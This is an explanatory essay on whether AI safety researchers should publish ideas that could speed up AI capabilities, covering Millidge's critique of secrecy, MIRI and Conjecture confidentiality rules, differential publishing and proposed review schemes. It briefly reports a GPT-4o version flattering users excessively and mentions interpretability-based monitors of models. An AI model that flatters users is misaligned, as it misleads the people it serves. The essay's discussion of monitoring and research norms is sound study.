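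Potts was defending interpretability against people who think it useless, so he had reason to count generously, and his list includes informal analysis that many people would not call interpretability. Much of the work on the list also had nothing to do with safety. The list is good evidence that understanding models can improve them, but much weaker evidence that safety researchers' publications have done so.

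He was less impressed by the benefits for safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part.

That balance has since shifted somewhat. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's interpretability team was moving from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its products now use methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider these methods reliable enough to be a main defence. Nate Soares had expected serious capabilities improvements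 to come before interpretability saved anyone. Interpretability has so far produced some useful capabilities improvements and some useful monitors, which does not settle whether he was right about the order.

Interpretability researchers are now studying the kind of model that H3 helped to inspire. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight word pairs and asked them to recall one. They found that the layers that use less compute determine what to look for, and the attention layers then retrieve it. When they moved the parts that determine what to look for from one company's model into another's, without retraining either, the second model still answered up to 94 per cent of questions correctly. The task is small and artificial, but they point out that such results show which layers a designer can remove or redesign without breaking recall. The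 same knowledge could help someone monitor a model or reduce the compute it needs.

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

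A leading AI company therefore believes that some facts could speed up its competitors, although it also has commercial reasons to keep them private. The redacted material came from inside a frontier developer and had presumably been tested at great expense, so it is weak evidence about the typical forum post. METR's finding about AI-assisted research may matter more for the norm. Gao and Chan argued in 2024 that untested ideas are worth little because finding out which ones work takes so much skilled effort. As AI systems take over more of that effort, a company can try more of the ideas it finds in public, so a post containing an untested idea becomes more useful to it than it was in 2024.

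## What does secrecy cost, and can private review work?

A few posts may well speed up AI, but keeping ideas private also does harm, mostly to safety research. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, accepted the norm when he joined the field but changed his mind after seeing how people used it. He explained why in an August 2023 essay, which a LessWrong user reposted as *the problem with infohazards as a concept*. Millidge thinks people keep far too many ideas secret, though he agrees that some are dangerous. For example, he thinks anyone who finds a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet about it.

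### Millidge's critique

The main drawback of secrecy that Millidge describes is lost feedback. A researcher who tells nobody about an idea never hears that it is wrong, or that somebody tried it years ago. Such researchers rarely search the literature, because a proper search is slow and seems pointless for an idea they don't intend to pursue. Testing the idea would mean doing capabilities work, which their colleagues may frown on, so they leave it untested and go on believing in it. He writes that people have often described supposedly very dangerous ideas to him that he recognised from papers several years old, which had reported mixed results.

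He adds that an apparent gap in the literature may just reflect earlier failed attempts, since researchers seldom publish experiments that did not work.

His experience is good evidence that this happens but weaker evidence of how often, because he heard only the ideas people were willing to tell him. Someone with a truly dangerous idea may have said nothing.

Secrets also bring status. Anyone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears clever and responsible, and nobody can show the idea is worthless without seeing it. Inside an organisation, access to secret projects becomes a mark of rank. Millidge thinks most people who exaggerate do so in good faith, but he warns that a cynical leader can use secrecy to avoid explaining decisions or to stop employees from telling each other about bad behaviour.

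He also argues that secrecy shuts out newcomers. Most progress in machine learning has come from very many people building on each other's work. He writes that if only those who were already experts in 2012 had been able to read about new advances, almost everybody who has contributed since could not have entered the field. The usual remedy is to let a small group of trusted people see everything, but he expects such a group to get overloaded with requests for judgements. He doubts, too, that the people who happened to be prominent early on will have most of the ideas that alignment needs.

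Millidge would call an idea infohazardous only if there is strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works in experiments on real systems at scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers do not already know it reasonably well.
4. It is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

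The student with the cheaper training method could probably post it under these conditions, because she has tested it only on a small model. Lawrence Chan's stricter advice would have made her reconsider. Millidge's second condition is also expensive to check. Someone without a large computing budget cannot test whether a method works at scale, and by default would publish it and let a company find out.

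Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's workings bear on AI safety, almost certainly wrote a long reply disputing the second condition for another reason. He argued that if AGI requires a fundamentally new approach, the early pieces of that approach will not improve today's systems. He compared them to rocket fuel in a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, where the fuel is real progress but makes no aeroplane faster. For this reason, he thought theoretical neuroscience was the most hazardous AI-related work, even though its models do nothing impressive yet.

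Byrnes also thought the risk depends on who is speaking. An unknown person who names the right new approach will probably be ignored, while a prominent researcher who says the same thing in a conference keynote might not be. As a different test, he suggested asking whether capabilities researchers will find and publish the idea anyway before AGI arrives. If they will, a safety researcher can work on something else until they do, and then discuss it freely. If the idea turns out to be wrong, little has been lost by waiting.

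Waiting to post an idea is sensible for someone with plenty of other useful work. Posting does little harm if rivals are about to publish the idea anyway, so the argument for waiting is strongest when they are far from publishing it. But a long wait delays any safety research that depends on the idea.

### Confidentiality at MIRI

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep its research results internal by default. Staff would release a result only if somebody decided to, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, described what confidentiality was like for one small team in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue with the users Bird Concept and Raemon.

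Nate Soares mentored the team for about four hours a day, one week in six. According to Kwa, Soares withheld most of his detailed views on how AI works because they were close to capabilities insights. The team could share its own ideas at its discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the project was meant to teach team members to think like Soares, they found it hard to tell which ideas were his. Before sharing anything, they would have had to trace its parts back to earlier ideas, which gave them a strong reason to share nothing.

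Kwa concluded that his team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). Near the end of the project, they discussed it with an outside researcher, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa suggested that a team like his could work in public until it began producing impressive results, and then go private.

Kwa's teammate Jeremy Gillen found the security rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. Kwa attributed the project's poor results mainly to inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and difficulty communicating with Soares. Secrecy was therefore only one of several problems, though it kept out critics who might have spotted the others.

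Soares responded in the comments that the team had misunderstood the arrangement. He said he had made the agreement with Vivek Hebbar, another team member, and that the others owed their confidentiality to Hebbar and his judgement, not to Soares. He accepted that he might have tried and failed to make this clear. He also said that some of his ideas might speed up AI, but that he was not confident any would, since most ideas do not work. If Soares is right about the agreement, his team spent months following a stricter rule than he had set, which is an easy mistake to make when people are nervous about discussing what the rules allow.

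Another participant had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people, but pointed out that researchers can decline to work under them. That is a fair defence of MIRI, though it applies less well to a forum-wide norm, which a new researcher cannot easily avoid.

### When caution becomes a habit

The sarcastically titled *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a LessWrong post from October 2023, took the complaint further. It argued that delaying AI had become an end in itself for people who were supposed to be making AI safe, and that they were leaving AI companies, avoiding promising research and withholding results in the hope of slowing progress slightly. It also argued that nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning a good deal about how to build any general intelligence,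 so a researcher who avoids everything useful for capabilities will probably avoid whatever might have solved alignment.

The writer listed these drawbacks at length but left readers to estimate how much delay the restraint had achieved. The longest reply was apparently also by Byrnes, who accepted most of the drawbacks but objected to the sweeping conclusion. He decides case by case whether to publish an idea or hold it back. He finds this stressful and never knows whether he has chosen correctly, but he considers it far better than a blanket rule. The writer replied that people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. In the writer's view, fear makes a vague chance of doing harm look more likely than an equally vague chance of doing good.

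Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, should publish more of what it learned from testing AI systems. He wrote the piece at the group's request. He favored sharing test results, the strengths and weaknesses of particular systems, and even small design improvements where the results would be hard to explain without them.

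Christiano's main reason for favoring published tests of model abilities was that people prepare badly for dangers they underestimate. A company that thinks its model is weak will not protect it properly from thieves, and a government will not regulate abilities it doesn't know about. Developers already have a good sense of what their models can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

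Christiano also thought the harm from speeding up progress was smaller than it looks, particularly for language model agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. He guessed that if publishing brings progress forward by one day now, about half a day is regained later, because developers will already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the half day regained would make up for the day lost. But he thought the time regained could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.9 of a day, and at zero nothing would make up for the lost day.

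His argument is strong for test results but much weaker for training methods. Governments can use the news that a model can break into computer networks, but they gain little from learning how to train that model more cheaply. The benefit also depends on somebody acting on the information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how hard it can be to separate the two kinds.

### A procedure for interpretability results

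Byrnes's case-by-case approach needs a way to decide whether to publish each piece of work. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed differential publishing, in which researchers publish low-risk work widely and first show high-risk work only to a few trusted people. Most of the procedure would also suit research outside interpretability.

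Suppose a researcher finds where a language model records which of its statements are guesses. She builds a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, and it flags guesses presented as facts. She also notices that the model stores this record several times, and that deleting the extra copies cuts the memory needed for a long conversation by a fifth.

Her first step is to wait, because nobody can take back a result once it is online. She then considers whom she wants to reach. Hobbhahn and Chan describe four ways to share a result, from the smallest audience to the largest: a private document for a trusted circle, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a public preprint and a major conference. They think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers working on similar problems. Larger audiences mainly bring recruits, citations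 and credibility, and contain a higher share of people who care only about capabilities.

Next she weighs the benefit against the risk. Fundamental insights into how networks work are the riskiest, because they can lead to new designs or training methods. Methods that only detect something, such as her probe, are less risky, and further examples of a known finding carry very little risk. So she would post the probe but describe the memory saving only in the private document. If she is unsure, she asks someone more senior. But if this is her first project and she has no mentor, Hobbhahn and Chan tell her not to worry much, since such projects are very unlikely to do great harm.

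The procedure gives her a reasonable answer, but it could be wrong. To explain the probe, she has to say where the model stores its record, and anyone who looks there may notice the copies. Hobbhahn and Chan also suspect that the more useful an interpretability result is for alignment, the more useful it will be for capabilities. If so, their procedure gives the least guidance on major results, which they expect to account for most of the good and harm. They warn that five harmless publications are no evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

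Weighing the benefits of publishing against the harms is hard to do honestly. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* breaks the decision into three ratios: how many people would use the work for alignment rather than capabilities, how much progress each use would produce, and how the good of faster alignment compares with the harm of faster capabilities. If a researcher estimates these at 1/10, 2 and 4, the product is 0.8, and she should hold the work back. If she changes the 2 to a 3, the product is 1.2, and she should publish. She has no data for choosing between the two estimates, and she probably wants to publish, which could bias her choice.

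Some readers thought the exercise too cautious. One made much the same numerical argument as Greenblatt, and added that LessWrong rewards people too much for looking careful. Another reader replied that publishing norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10 per cent, which would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. Neel Nanda, one of several researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan asked for their views, thought people's choice of projects mattered more. He thought work that would do direct harm if published is mostly not worth starting.

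### Conjecture's rules

A company can go further than a forum because it can tell its staff what to do. Under the internal policy that Conjecture shared in 2022, every project is secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project. Members of a named group, such as the staff of another safety organisation, may know about a private one. Staff may tell anyone about a public project, but are still asked to be discreet.

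Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the appointed coordinator, with access to everything and the power to settle disputes. He had three named successors. Anyone could ask to start a secret project, and the default was to agree, so Leahy had to give reasons for any refusal. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree. To make a private project public, all its members had to agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as trusted outsiders, but had not yet confirmed anyone. Deliberate leaks meant dismissal, even for senior leaders.

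The company justified these divisions with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but it is still a good reason to keep a circle small. However, a small circle also provides less of the feedback that Millidge wants.

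Conjecture anticipated some of his other criticisms. Its managers wrote that access to a secret was not a sign of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. They also acknowledged that people whose friends are mostly colleagues can become isolated when they cannot talk about their work. Two employees volunteered as confidants, and the company considered giving secret projects an emotional support person who would know only the outline.

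But the rules made it much easier to make something secret than to lift the secrecy, which encourages the overuse that Millidge complains about. They also treated Conjecture's interest in using a technique to train networks faster as hazardous to reveal, even though the technique was already published. Millidge did not name the organisations he had in mind, so his essay can't be taken as a judgment of this policy. It does suggest that a written statement is not enough to stop people from treating secrets as a mark of rank.

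### Writers with nobody to ask

Conjecture expects its staff, and Hobbhahn and Chan expect their readers, to know someone suitable to consult. Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that the trusted circle usually leaves out people new to the field, who are the least able to judge an idea for themselves. Tamsin Leake conceded that there was "currently no infrastructure" for sharing research privately. She suggested that writers without contacts stop thinking about AI if they found it too hard to stay quiet, and take up something else, such as a video game.

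The LessWrong user alarmed by a capabilities paper got conflicting answers. Besides the advice to talk to a confidant or to post the paper on the site, one person suggested emailing Anthropic and, if nobody there seemed to understand, trying the next friendliest alignment researchers in turn. Another linked to a form run by the effective altruism community health team and said that an organisation to handle such cases was being developed. A third thought there was no good solution. The user later added that the paper had turned out to be minor "again", though the approach still looked promising. This is the kind of false alarm Millidge describes, and a knowledgeable reviewer might have settled it in an afternoon.

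A commenter on Leake's essay proposed a technical solution in which only members in good standing could open "marked" posts. New members would need an endorsement from an existing one. Before opening a post, readers would have to declare that they were about to read it, and they would leave a receipt that others could see. If a member opened an unusual number of posts, the site would freeze their access until other members had talked to them. Critics called the system fragile, and one pointed out that a spy could take screenshots of posts and pass them on. The receipts would help identify a leaker who opened many posts, but not one who wanted only a single idea.

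Another commenter proposed a copy of the Alignment Forum with encrypted posts. An author would choose the readers, and only those readers' private keys could unlock the post, so the site's servers would store only unreadable text. The main objection was that people lose their keys. Authors would also need to know whom to choose, so the design would protect existing groups without helping anyone join one.

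The LessWrong user niplav and a co-author outlined a scheme in which a researcher would not at first have to trust a reader with a dangerous idea. The researcher writes the idea down and sends an organisation only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that does not reveal it. If somebody else later publishes the idea, the researcher submits the original text. The organisation checks that the text produces the same code, judges how dangerous the idea was, and pays the researcher for having kept quiet. Niplav and the co-author called the scheme Bad I.D.E.A. because they thought its disadvantages probably outweighed its advantages in biosecurity, though they thought the reverse for AI capabilities.

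The suggested payment is *dt*/*n* + *p*√*d*, where *d* is the danger, *t* the time the researcher kept the secret, *n* the number of people who found the idea, and *p* the chance that someone else would have found it anyway. This pays people to look for dangerous ideas, an obvious drawback that the proposers list themselves. They offer a second formula that subtracts (1 − *p*)√*d* instead of adding *p*√*d*, to penalise ideas that nobody else would have found. But for the worst ideas, the penalty is small compared with the reward. With a danger of 100, a wait of two years, one discoverer and a *p* of zero, the researcher would lose 10 from a reward of 200. The scheme also gives researchers no advice, so someone with a worthless idea could guard it for years.

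None of these proposals seems to have become a working service. As of December 2026, no publicly known organisation offers confidential opinions to any writer who wants to know whether an AI idea is safe to post, and there is no public sign that the one under development ever opened. An informal group could be doing this quietly, but a writer without contacts would have no way to find it. Such a service would also face the overload that Millidge predicts, and its reviewers would have an incentive to be too cautious, because they may be blamed for approving a harmful post, while hardly anyone will notice if they hold back a useful one.

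### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies may hold the largest collection of unpublished safety work. In a May 2026 note, alignment researcher Daniel Tan suggested that they probably have a store of alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models (Tan, 2026, *Notes*). He thought this might explain why Anthropic's recent post on shaping the motivations of its Claude models gave so little detail. He called it a huge gap that somebody needs to address.

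Tan's guess is plausible, though a company might publish little for other reasons, such as a lack of time. Companies shape a model's character and improve its skills in the same later stages of training, so an exact account of one would often reveal the other. Such secrecy does little to slow the company that has the findings, since it can use them in its next model. It may slow competitors, but it also makes outside safety researchers repeat work already done and stops them from checking whether the company's methods are as good as it believes.
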